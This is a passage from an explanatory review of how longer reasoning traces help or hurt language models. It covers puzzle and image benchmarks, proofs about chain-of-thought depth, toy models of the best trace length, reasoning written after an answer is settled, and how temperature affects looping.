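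Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them. They left these puzzles out of the revised version and argued that their conclusion stands because the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was no longer a problem, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little difficulty with a boat for two, the setting in which Shojaee and colleagues reported failure at three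 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few valid sequences.

The River Crossing failures came partly from the particular models tested and partly from puzzles that had no solution. The Hanoi failures were real, and they show that mid-2025 models working without tools couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred dependent steps in text and didn't use their spare tokens to work more carefully. This is a narrower finding than a general limit on reasoning.

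*LEAD* (2026) still uses the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle to study how models make mistakes over long sequences, but no one appears to have published results for the original test on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest recent result, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when it could reuse its earlier reasoning, which suggests large progress.

### Easy questions

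Gema and colleagues found that accuracy did not drop with longer thinking on GSM8K or three similar sets of arithmetic problems. The models had near-perfect accuracy with little thinking and kept it with more. Shojaee and colleagues found that on the smallest puzzles, models often reached the right solution early in a trace and then went on to explore wrong ones. Extra tokens on such questions mostly add cost and delay.

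*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, though each had stumped at least one earlier model. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each, 16 answers in all, was 85.8%.

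If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 correct answers in a row would happen only 61% of the time. Most errors must therefore come from a minority of questions that the models repeatedly get wrong, and the rest need no further thinking. More reasoning did improve results on text and symbol questions, so some extra reasoning is worthwhile when a system has to get the same simple task right thousands of times. It helped far less on questions about images, which produced 73% of the wrong answers.

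### Questions about images

The strongest evidence that longer thinking fails to help 2026 models comes from visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 of them, including counting objects. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort multiplied the cost per question nearly a hundredfold but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6% (two questions to nine). Fable 5 gained nothing from a 31-fold increase in cost. People scored far higher than any of the models. The paper attributes the failures to models not picking up the right details from the image, which more text can't fix, much as it can't supply a missing fact.

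The effect of longer thinking on mazes depended on the model. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium, so a little thinking gave it most of the gain. Longer thinking didn't help the Claude models, which solved between two and six mazes at every setting, perhaps because they couldn't read the maze correctly.

Effort helped more in *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of 125 interactive puzzles like those that websites use to block bots. Between the lowest and highest effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. One likely reason is that the model sees the result of each action, so it keeps receiving new information, as it does with a search tool.

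However, the amount of thinking didn't predict which model was best. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%. Astra's thinking was 2.3 times as long on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1's was twice as long. For Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, thinking was almost equally long on both.

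## Why do extra tokens help, and why do the gains run out?

Extra tokens help because a language model can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step computation before it picks its next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there. A longer trace also leaves room to try an approach, check it and try another. The gains run out because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and because a model often keeps writing after it has settled on its answer. Much of the explanation for the gains is supported by mathematical proofs. The explanations for the limit are simple formulas fitted to small experiments, and two of them differ on where the mistakes come from.

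### Written steps add depth

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that passes its input up through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer can use only what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. A model with 60 layers can therefore do roughly 60 rounds of computation in sequence before it picks a token. A longer question adds parallel computation within each layer, but it doesn't add layers.

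A written token gets around this because the model reads it back on the next pass. Suppose the model must decide whether the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has an odd or even number of ones, a problem called parity. It can write the running answer after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so it is easy to compute in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds, depending on how many steps the model may write for an input of n tokens:

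| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Barely more, and still not whether a path links two points in a directed network |
| About n | Also everything a finite-state machine can do (a device that reads its input once and remembers only which of a few states it is in) |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

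*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for transformers that round their numbers, as real ones do. With T written steps, such a model can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. With no limit on the length of the trace, a transformer can simulate any computer program, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). In the usual proof, the model writes out the program's state and memory as it runs.

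Some of these results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures. The results also describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not find. For example, a transformer can in principle solve parity without writing any intermediate tokens, but trained transformers consistently fail on long strings.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that if an experimenter replaces a model's trace with something that doesn't depend on the trace's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

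In one experiment, small transformers had to multiply a sequence of 8 to 128 elements of a group, such as a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out the running product solved sequences of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Models trained without a written trace failed once the sequence was too long for their number of layers, and models with more layers could handle longer sequences.

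Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME. Erasing the finished trace on those tests lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 points. Some of that drop may occur because reasoning models rarely have to answer from an empty trace. Shuffling the trace's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the trace did. One pass can pick out an answer that is already written in the trace, whatever order the sentences are in.

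Meaningless tokens can help too, but only on some problems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and Merrill, 2024) shows that transformers trained to write a row of dots in place of a chain of thought can solve two algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve without intermediate tokens. The dots let the model compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't carry a result from one step to the next. That is consistent with the modest gain Gemini 2.5 Flash got on factual questions from repeating "Let me think.", because recalling a fact doesn't take a long series of dependent steps.

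### How long the trace has to be

For some problems, the number of reasoning steps a model writes has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved this for parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a path through a network in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. Their proof covers a simplified transformer in which each attention head, the part of a layer that takes in information from earlier text, reads one position at a time.

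In parity, every input bit affects the answer. If the trace is much shorter than the input, an adversary can fix some of the bits so that the attention heads only ever look at those, and the remaining bits then can't affect the answer. So a trace that computes parity can't be that short. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded if they wrote only every third running answer, but not if they skipped many more.

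Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, proved similar bounds from a different starting point, a limit on how much information a transformer can move while producing one token. They studied three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers that add up to zero with a third in modular arithmetic, and finding a path through a network. All three need a number of tokens at least proportional to the input size. Some hard problems need fewer, though. Following a chain of k pointers through a list takes only about k tokens, however long the list is.

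They then gave GPT-5.2 500 questions at each of six sizes, from 5 items to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the questions grew. At low, medium and high effort, it was nearly perfect, and its thinking tokens rose roughly in line with the size of the question. On these tasks, low effort already allowed enough tokens for every step the problem needs, so medium and high effort did not improve accuracy.

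With internal reasoning off and its working limited to 50 or 100 words, GPT-5.2 became less accurate as the questions grew. With a 200-word limit, it was nearly perfect on two of the three tasks even at the largest size. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports the same kind of threshold for ordinary benchmark questions, where a model succeeds only if its chain of thought is longer than some minimum for that question.

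These results explain why accuracy rises with length and then levels off. They don't explain why it would ever fall.

### Trying, checking and going back

The theorems also assume that the model has a method and only needs to carry it out. On a competition problem, the model usually has to find the method, and a longer trace lets it make several attempts.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and the model checks each one before moving on. A perfect check always spots a wrong answer. The flawed check below accepts one in five wrong answers but never rejects a right one. If the model runs out of attempts, it gives its last answer.

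| Attempts | Accuracy with a perfect check (%) | Accuracy with a flawed check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 47 |
| 3 | 66 | 56 |
| 5 | 83 | 64 |
| 10 | 97 | 68 |

Each additional attempt adds less than the one before. With the flawed check, accuracy never gets above 68%, because the model sooner or later accepts a wrong answer. The limit depends on the quality of the check, so extra attempts help more when answers are easy to check. A model can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it has no similar way to check a half-remembered fact. This may partly explain why gpt-oss gained so much more from high effort on AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

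The evidence on how much real models gain from checking is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys it. In one study it covers, reasoning models beat ordinary ones mainly by exploring more varied solution paths, and their individual steps were not much more accurate. In another, when a model went back over its work, it mostly confirmed the answer it had. Training on examples that include this kind of reflection still improved the model's first attempts.

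Failed attempts also stay in the trace, and Feng and colleagues showed that models do worse when an abandoned attempt is left in.

### A toy model of the best length

A simple formula shows how the gain from smaller steps and the cost of having more of them combine. It is an illustration and doesn't come from data. Suppose a model splits a problem into N steps, and each step fails with probability h/N² + e. Here h is the difficulty of the problem, so the first part shrinks as the steps get smaller. The second part, e, is the chance of a slip that can happen in a step of any size, such as a miscopied digit. The answer is right only if every step is:

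success = (1 − h/N² − e)^N

The middle column below uses h = 4 and e = 0.01. The last column is for a model that corrects three-quarters of its slips, which lowers e to 0.0025.

| Steps | Success (%) | Success with repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 31 |
| 10 | 60 | 65 |
| 20 | 67 | 78 |
| 40 | 60 | 82 |
| 100 | 35 | 75 |

With 4 steps, each step is too big and fails about a quarter of the time, while with 100 steps almost every failure is a slip. When the failure rates are small, the logarithm of the success rate is close to −(h/N + eN). This is highest when the two terms are equal, at N = √(h/e), which is 20 steps in the middle column and 40 in the last.

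Repairing slips therefore raises the peak and moves it to a larger number of steps. A model that repaired 99% of its slips would do best at 200 steps and succeed 96% of the time. If it repaired oversized steps as often as slips, the peak would rise but stay at 20 steps, because both terms would shrink by the same factor.

Checking can also lower accuracy. In most of the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 lost a correct answer by reconsidering and rejecting it. These false alarms increase e, so accuracy peaks at fewer tokens.

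The formula assumes that a longer trace means smaller steps, which isn't true when software adds "Wait" to a finished trace, because the problem has already been split up and solved. The new text can repair an error or introduce one, but it can't make the earlier steps easier. This may be why long forced traces harmed small models so much. A peak in the curve doesn't prove that slips cause it, since Ghosal and colleagues got the same shape from answers that become more varied.

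### Deriving the best length from step errors

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, derived a best length in much the same way. Their problem is a sum with T additions, which a model works out in N steps. Its accuracy is

A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N

M is the model's capability, roughly how many additions it can manage in one step. C is the size of the hardest sum it was trained to handle, and α is a constant. T/C is the chance of setting up the next step wrongly, and T/(NM) is the chance of then getting it wrong. Accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. When T/C is small, the peak is near

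N = √(TC/2) / M

so harder problems need more steps. More capable models need fewer, which matters for why models differ in how much they write.

In this simple version, splitting a problem up helps little. A step half the size fails half as often, but there are twice as many steps, so the total risk stays near T/M. If a sum is twice the size the model can manage in one step, accuracy can't exceed about 14% (leaving out α), even with unlimited steps and no mistakes in setting them up. The toy model avoids this because a step half the size fails a quarter as often. Wu and colleagues also prove that a peak exists for more general error rates. They don't model checking or backtracking separately, so their formula can't show how repairs move the peak.

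They tested the idea on small GPT-2 models trained to add up numbers in steps of different sizes. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures for sums with 24 additions:

| Steps | Accuracy (%) | Failure rate per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 95 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 94 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 89 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 68 | 1.6 |

Accuracy fell with more steps, as Wu and colleagues predicted. But the failure rate per step rose by more than half between 12 and 24 steps, when it should have fallen because each step was easier. One small experiment isn't enough to show why, but the pattern is consistent with the model making more mistakes as its trace gets longer.

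The same paper reports a best length for larger models on hard MATH problems. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best length beat the longest by up to 40 points. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions to each question and picked the length that did best on those same samples, which makes the gap look bigger than it is. The Qwen2.5 models also had no reasoning training.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length without assuming a slip rate. They treat an answer as a choice among m options and argue that the error grows as m^(2/d), where d measures how varied the inputs are. With d = 3, choosing among a million answers at once gives an error proportional to 10,000. Splitting that choice into about nine choices among four or five options each gives a total error of about 25 on the same scale. Splitting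 it into twenty yes-or-no choices gives about 32, which is worse because even the easiest choice carries some risk. With only four possible answers, choosing directly gives a lower error than making two yes-or-no choices.

These figures are upper limits on the error, so they suggest which method is better but don't prove it. The best number of steps also depends heavily on d, which is hard to measure. With d = 10, the best number would be about three instead of nine.

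### Mistakes that grow with the trace

In the formula from Wu and colleagues, a step is as likely to fail at the end of a trace as at the beginning. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps fail more often. They studied tasks where a model must track an exact state through many changes. They attribute the failures to attention, which spreads over more text as the trace grows, making it harder for the model to pick out the current state.

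They model the failure rate at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the starting rate, γ is how fast attention decays and L is the number of steps over which it stays useful. For GPT-4o, their values give 2% plus 0.1 points for every step, so the rate is 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. The table compares this with a rate that stays at 2%:

| Steps | Success at a constant 2% (%) | Success at a rising rate (%) |
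|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 77 |
| 22 | 64 | 50 |
| 30 | 55 | 34 |
| 50 | 37 | 10 |

The rising rate closely matches GPT-4o's results on puzzles that involve putting a list in order through a series of swaps. Guo, Wu and Yiu fitted the values to those results, so the match isn't an independent test. They call the point where accuracy drops to 50% the deterministic horizon. It fell between 19 and 31 steps across 12 models.

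Their evidence that attention is the cause is weaker. In open models, attention spread out as traces grew, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out. But they estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in the failure rate, and they didn't measure the process they think produces the rest. They also measured the depth of each puzzle (the fewest swaps that solve it) rather than the position of each mistake, and deeper puzzles may simply be harder.

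### Where the two accounts disagree

If Wu and colleagues are right, a model that writes traces of the right length should recover much of the lost accuracy. In their tests, a 6-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a 9-layer model trained on solutions of mixed lengths. Under Guo, Wu and Yiu's account, such training should help little on tasks past the horizon, because the model would still have to read its state back from a long trace.

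Guo, Wu and Yiu tried several ways of helping, and measured the gain over ordinary reasoning on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

| Help given | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Encouragement to reason for longer | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Being told how many swaps the solution takes | 3.6 to 6.9 |
| Training on 5,000 traces of the best length | 0.9 |
| Using a program that solves the puzzle | more than 50 |

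The training result comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and a bigger model or more data might have gained more. Guo, Wu and Yiu also chose their own cut-off of five points for what the rival account would predict, and Wu and colleagues never stated one. Telling models the number of swaps produced an average gain of 5.7 points, which is above that cut-off. The evidence leans towards an obstacle that better-chosen lengths don't remove, but it is far from decisive.

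Both accounts could be right, with oversized steps causing most of the errors in short traces and fading attention causing more of them in long ones. A direct test would keep every step the same size and record how often a model fails at step 5, step 50 and step 500. The higher failure rate in the 24-step sums is weak evidence that the rate rises at later steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy on AIME rises and then falls as traces get longer for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but natural traces can't show which account is right. Both accounts predict that pattern, and it would also appear if models wrote more when an attempt was going badly.

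The horizon of 19 to 31 steps applies to models from 2025 and earlier working without tools on exact state-tracking, not to reasoning in general. Guo, Wu and Yiu expect longer thinking to keep helping on tasks with fewer dependent steps. Larger models had longer horizons, at 28 steps for those with 70 billion parameters or more and 19 or 20 for those with 7 or 8 billion.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

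Many of the later tokens in a trace may contribute nothing to the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model had in effect chosen its answer. At the end of each reasoning step, they translated the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer already had a probability above 30%, they counted the model as committed and checked whether the written trace had reached that answer yet.

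Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the internal signal and the trace agreed at only 61.9% of steps. The most common mismatch, accounting for 58.0% of the 168,302 total, was a step where the signal had already stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. That share ranged from 37.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 75.4% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

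The 58.0% is a share of the mismatches, so it doesn't mean 58% of all thinking tokens are wasted. Li, Yang and colleagues also report that the answer never changed during these steps, but that is partly because they selected the steps for their lack of change. Their method checks only for the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the text of these steps. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, well within chance variation, so the models weren't relying on the content of those steps.

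This is consistent with the large losses that He and colleagues found when they erased whole traces. A model may need the early part of its trace to reach an answer but not the rest. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a trace, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Guan and colleagues found that most thinking tokens come after accuracy first peaks, which also fits this explanation.

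The extra text uses tokens even when it does no harm. Confirming a right answer adds nothing on that question, but the same kind of check may catch an error on another, and a model can't easily predict which checks will be useless.

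## How does temperature change the length of a reasoning trace?

Raising the temperature from zero towards one usually shortens the average trace of an open reasoning model. At low temperatures these models often loop, repeating the same text or steps without making progress, and a looping trace tends to run until it hits the token limit. Models that rarely loop show little change in trace length, and sometimes their traces get longer.

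### Counting loops

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, giving 1,200 responses per temperature, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response.

They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 consecutive tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They chose a strict definition deliberately. Loosening it to 10 tokens and 10 repeats raised the share of looping responses from QwQ-32B at temperature zero from 4% to 49%, but when they read the extra cases, nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that kept reusing one algebraic expression. The strict test can miss a trace that repeats the same reasoning in different words.

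At temperature zero, all nine models looped in 4% to 76% of their responses, and small models and distilled students generally looped most. As the temperature rose, average length fell and loops became less common, largely disappearing at the higher temperatures.

A minority of looping traces can raise the average length substantially. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small distilled student, looped in 30% of its responses at temperature zero. Suppose those responses all ran to a 30,000-token limit and the other 70% averaged 10,000 tokens. The overall average would be 16,000 tokens, instead of 10,000 with no looping, and a 60,000-token limit would raise it to 25,000. Average length at temperature zero therefore depends partly on the experimenter's token limit, so low-temperature lengths from studies with different limits aren't comparable.

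Pipis and colleagues also ran two of the model families on GPQA Diamond, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 with four responses per question, to check that the pattern wasn't limited to mathematics. They report that their main observations held, including that small models and students loop more.

Models loop more often on harder problems. For each model, Pipis and colleagues took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of the four AIME exams, ranked by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then counted loops at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Ranking the problems at a different temperature was sensible because a loop at temperature zero usually prevents a correct answer, which would make any problem look hard.

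Unlike the other models, Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often gave the correct answer and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. This kind of loop can start only after a model has solved the problem, which happens more often on easy problems.

Some tasks produce far more loops than AIME does. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems that tend to cause them, including long division, square roots to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Under the same decoding settings, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of these problems and 7% of AIME 2025. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but models still got stuck repeating digits at a temperature of 1. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 and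 Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5% of the set and on none of the AIME problems.

### An easy step back and a hard step forward

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in what a model learned, and they describe two ways these errors cause loops. In one, which they call risk aversion, the step that would make progress is hard to learn, while a step that repeats earlier work is easy to learn.

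One of their examples is an AIME problem about sorting twelve letters into six two-letter words. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly. It then had to work out which pairings put the letter G in the last word, but it kept repeating that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order and never moved on.

Suppose a model's training text contains n kinds of situation, all equally common. In each kind, the text takes a different correct step forward with probability 1 − p, and the same step back with probability p. If the model can't tell the situations apart, it has to give one set of probabilities for all of them, and its average training loss is

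loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

where q₀ is the probability the model gives to the step back and q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities it gives to the steps forward. This kind of loss is lowest when each predicted probability matches how often the option occurs. So q₀ = p, and each step forward gets (1 − p)/n. The step back keeps its full share, while the forward steps have to split theirs.

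With 0.7 for going forward and 0.3 for going back:

| Look-alike steps forward (n) | Probability of each | Probability of going back | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | goes forward |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | goes forward |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | loops |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | loops |

With five ways forward (n = 5), a model sampling at temperature 1 still goes forward 70% of the time. Greedy decoding steps back instead, because it picks the single most likely option and the step back is more likely than any one of the five. The model then returns to the same choice and steps back again.

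This mechanism requires training text that often goes back to earlier steps, as reasoning traces do when they restate, double-check and start over. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is why many ordinary chat models loop much less than the reasoning models built from them.

### The graph task

Pipis and colleagues built a small task in which they could list every possible next step, which is impossible for a real reasoning trace. The model gets a network with a start point that leads to a junction. Five branches leave the junction, each four points long, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The labels change every time. The training examples are walks that move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

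Only the step at the junction is hard to learn, because choosing the right branch requires tracing it to its end first. A transformer with 85 million parameters, trained on two million of these walks, behaved much as the formula predicts. With greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal 5.48% of the time, below the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

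The formula also shows how quickly temperature breaks the loop. These figures assume that the choice at the junction depends only on being there, and not on what the walk has done before:

| Temperature | Chance of going back at each visit (%) | Average visits before taking a branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | it never takes one |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.4 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts about eight visits, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 cuts only another half a visit. At temperature 0.2, the trained model went back from the junction 6.16 times on average, compared with nine in the calculation. One likely reason is that a transformer reads the whole walk so far, and in this experiment the probability of going back tended to fall as the visits added up.

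Temperature helped the model leave the junction but didn't improve its choice of branch, so its accuracy rose only to about 20%, the same as picking at random. The training walks never tried a wrong branch, so the model took the same branch after every restart.

In a second version the training walks sometimes did explore. At the junction they took the right branch half the time, a wrong one 20% of the time, and went back 30% of the time. A model trained on these walks reached the goal 72.25% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Loops were no longer the problem. The model gave the right branch too little probability and wasted steps on the others. (Picking among the five branches blindly would take about 87 steps if no limit cut the walks short.)

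These numbers come from the revised paper. Taehyun Kim, an outside reader, had found that the original synthetic models trained on padding, the filler that makes sequences equally long. Pipis and colleagues retrained them, which changed some details but not the main conclusions. The AIME and GPQA results didn't involve those models.

Something similar happens in the letter problem. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens. GPT-5 judged whether each one contained a useful new idea:

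| Model continuing the trace | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student) | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| QwQ-32B (its teacher) | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The higher temperature helped the student, but most of its continuations still made no progress. This is one trace, chosen because it looped, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### Taking the same wrong turn again

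Loops can also form when the model has learned almost exactly the right probabilities. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one picked one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. No step in these walks is hard to learn. A perfect learner gives each branch a probability of 0.2 and needs five tries on average.

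The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and the errors persisted. The most likely branch at the junction stayed the same from one visit to the next 80.46% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely branch, however small its lead, so the model took its most-visited branch 11.84 times on average and found the goal in only 44.43% of cases.

The model's learned probabilities already favor certain branches. Copying what it has just done can't be the whole explanation, because the second most likely branch also stayed the same 60.29% of the time, and greedy decoding never takes that branch.

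A little randomness in sampling largely offsets such small errors. If one branch has a probability of 0.25 and the other four have 0.1875 each, greedy decoding takes the first branch every time. The model takes it 51% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 25% of the time at temperature 1. In the experiment, accuracy rose to about 99% at every temperature tested above zero. At temperature 1 the walks averaged 29.56 steps, almost the same as the 29.92 of a perfect learner.

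Adjusting temperature is enough to get traces of nearly the right length if the model's probabilities are nearly right. If they are badly wrong, sampling from them removes the loops but leaves the traces much too long, by a factor of 2.7 in the exploring version of the graph task.

Pipis and colleagues see signs of this mechanism in another AIME trace, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction about five more times. The example fits the mechanism only loosely, since the teacher escaped the loop in all 50 continuations from that point at temperature 0.7, while the student escaped in 19. A gap that wide suggests that the student had learned something quite wrong, rather than just a slight preference between equally good options.

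Both causes can also work together. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the right branch half the time and each of four wrong branches with probability 0.125. After a failed try, a model that can't tell the branches apart gives 0.125 to the branch it just left, because that branch must be one of the four. It splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, or about 0.097 each, so the failed branch becomes the most likely single choice. Greedy decoding found the goal 15.0% of the time, compared with 79.8% for sampling at temperature 1.

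Changing the training can remove loops even under greedy decoding. When the random-branch walks were slightly less likely to revisit a branch they had already tried, greedy decoding stopped looping and accuracy reached 100%. Evidence from real models is more limited. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a method aimed at responses that run out of tokens. The share of its greedy responses that hit an 8,192-token limit fell from 25.4% to 16.9%.

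### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a model has repeated itself a few times, it becomes more and more likely to keep repeating itself. In both of the AIME traces above, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Holtzman and colleagues had seen the same thing in GPT-2.

A model learns from its training data that text which has already repeated many times usually keeps repeating. Pipis and colleagues showed that a small share of the data is enough to teach this. In the version of the graph task with the hard junction, they replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. In most walks, the model's probability of going back then climbed towards 1 as the visits added up. Without those examples, it stayed close to 0.3 in the exploring version.

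Bayes' rule shows how quickly an ideal predictor can recognise a looping walk. An ordinary walk goes from the junction to the start and back with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while a looping walk always does, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the walk is looping by almost five. For this predictor, the probability of a looping walk is 0.1% at the first visit to the junction, 13% after three round trips, 78% after five and 94% after six.

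At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the rare looping examples raised the average number of returns from 6.16 to 33.52 and cut accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%. In the version with randomly chosen branches, they made little difference above temperature zero, because sampling usually broke the repetition before its probability could build up.

Duan and colleagues studied two open models, a 14-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and found that when a loop starts, the spread of probabilities over next tokens collapses almost at once. They link this to the models' attention, which goes mostly to a few fixed positions and the most recent text. When the recent text is itself a repeat, the models attend to little that could break the pattern. They also found that sentences start to repeat in meaning before they repeat word for word, often in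 a cluster of sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait".

A higher temperature is therefore much better at preventing a loop than at ending one. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to the next repeated token, sampling leaves the loop about once in a thousand tokens at temperature 1, and about once in a million at temperature 0.5. Even after leaving the loop, the model may immediately return to it.

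### When a higher temperature makes traces longer

All of this assumes a model that loops. When a model doesn't loop, sampling adds steps that greedy decoding would skip. Pipis and colleagues saw this in an easier graph task with branches only two points long. The trained model could find the right branch, didn't loop, and reached the goal almost every time at every temperature. Its walks still got longer as the temperature rose, because it sometimes sampled the jump back to the start.

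For a perfect learner, greedy decoding finishes the walk in the minimum three moves. At temperature 1, with a 30% chance of starting over at each move, the walk takes 6.4 moves on average. The equivalent in a reasoning model would be an extra "Wait" that greedy decoding would not have chosen. Randomness can also shorten a healthy trace by picking the end-of-thinking token when it was only the second most likely option.

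Two small studies measured trace length at temperatures 0 and 0.6 and together found both increases and decreases. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3 models after compressing their weights from 16 bits each to 2, which reduces the computing resources needed per token but damages the model. Li and colleagues, who studied the text that models write after settling on an answer, ran a similar check on two uncompressed models.

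| Model and test | Length at 0 | Length at 0.6 | Accuracy at 0 (%) | Accuracy at 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2-bit, MATH-500 | 10,248 | 7,325 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2-bit, MATH-500 | 30,140 | 28,814 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 2,043 | 2,445 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B, ProsQA (planning puzzles) | 2,800 | 2,724 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

(The temperature check on the Qwen3 models doesn't name its test, but the accuracies at 0.6 are identical to the MATH-500 results elsewhere in the same paper.)

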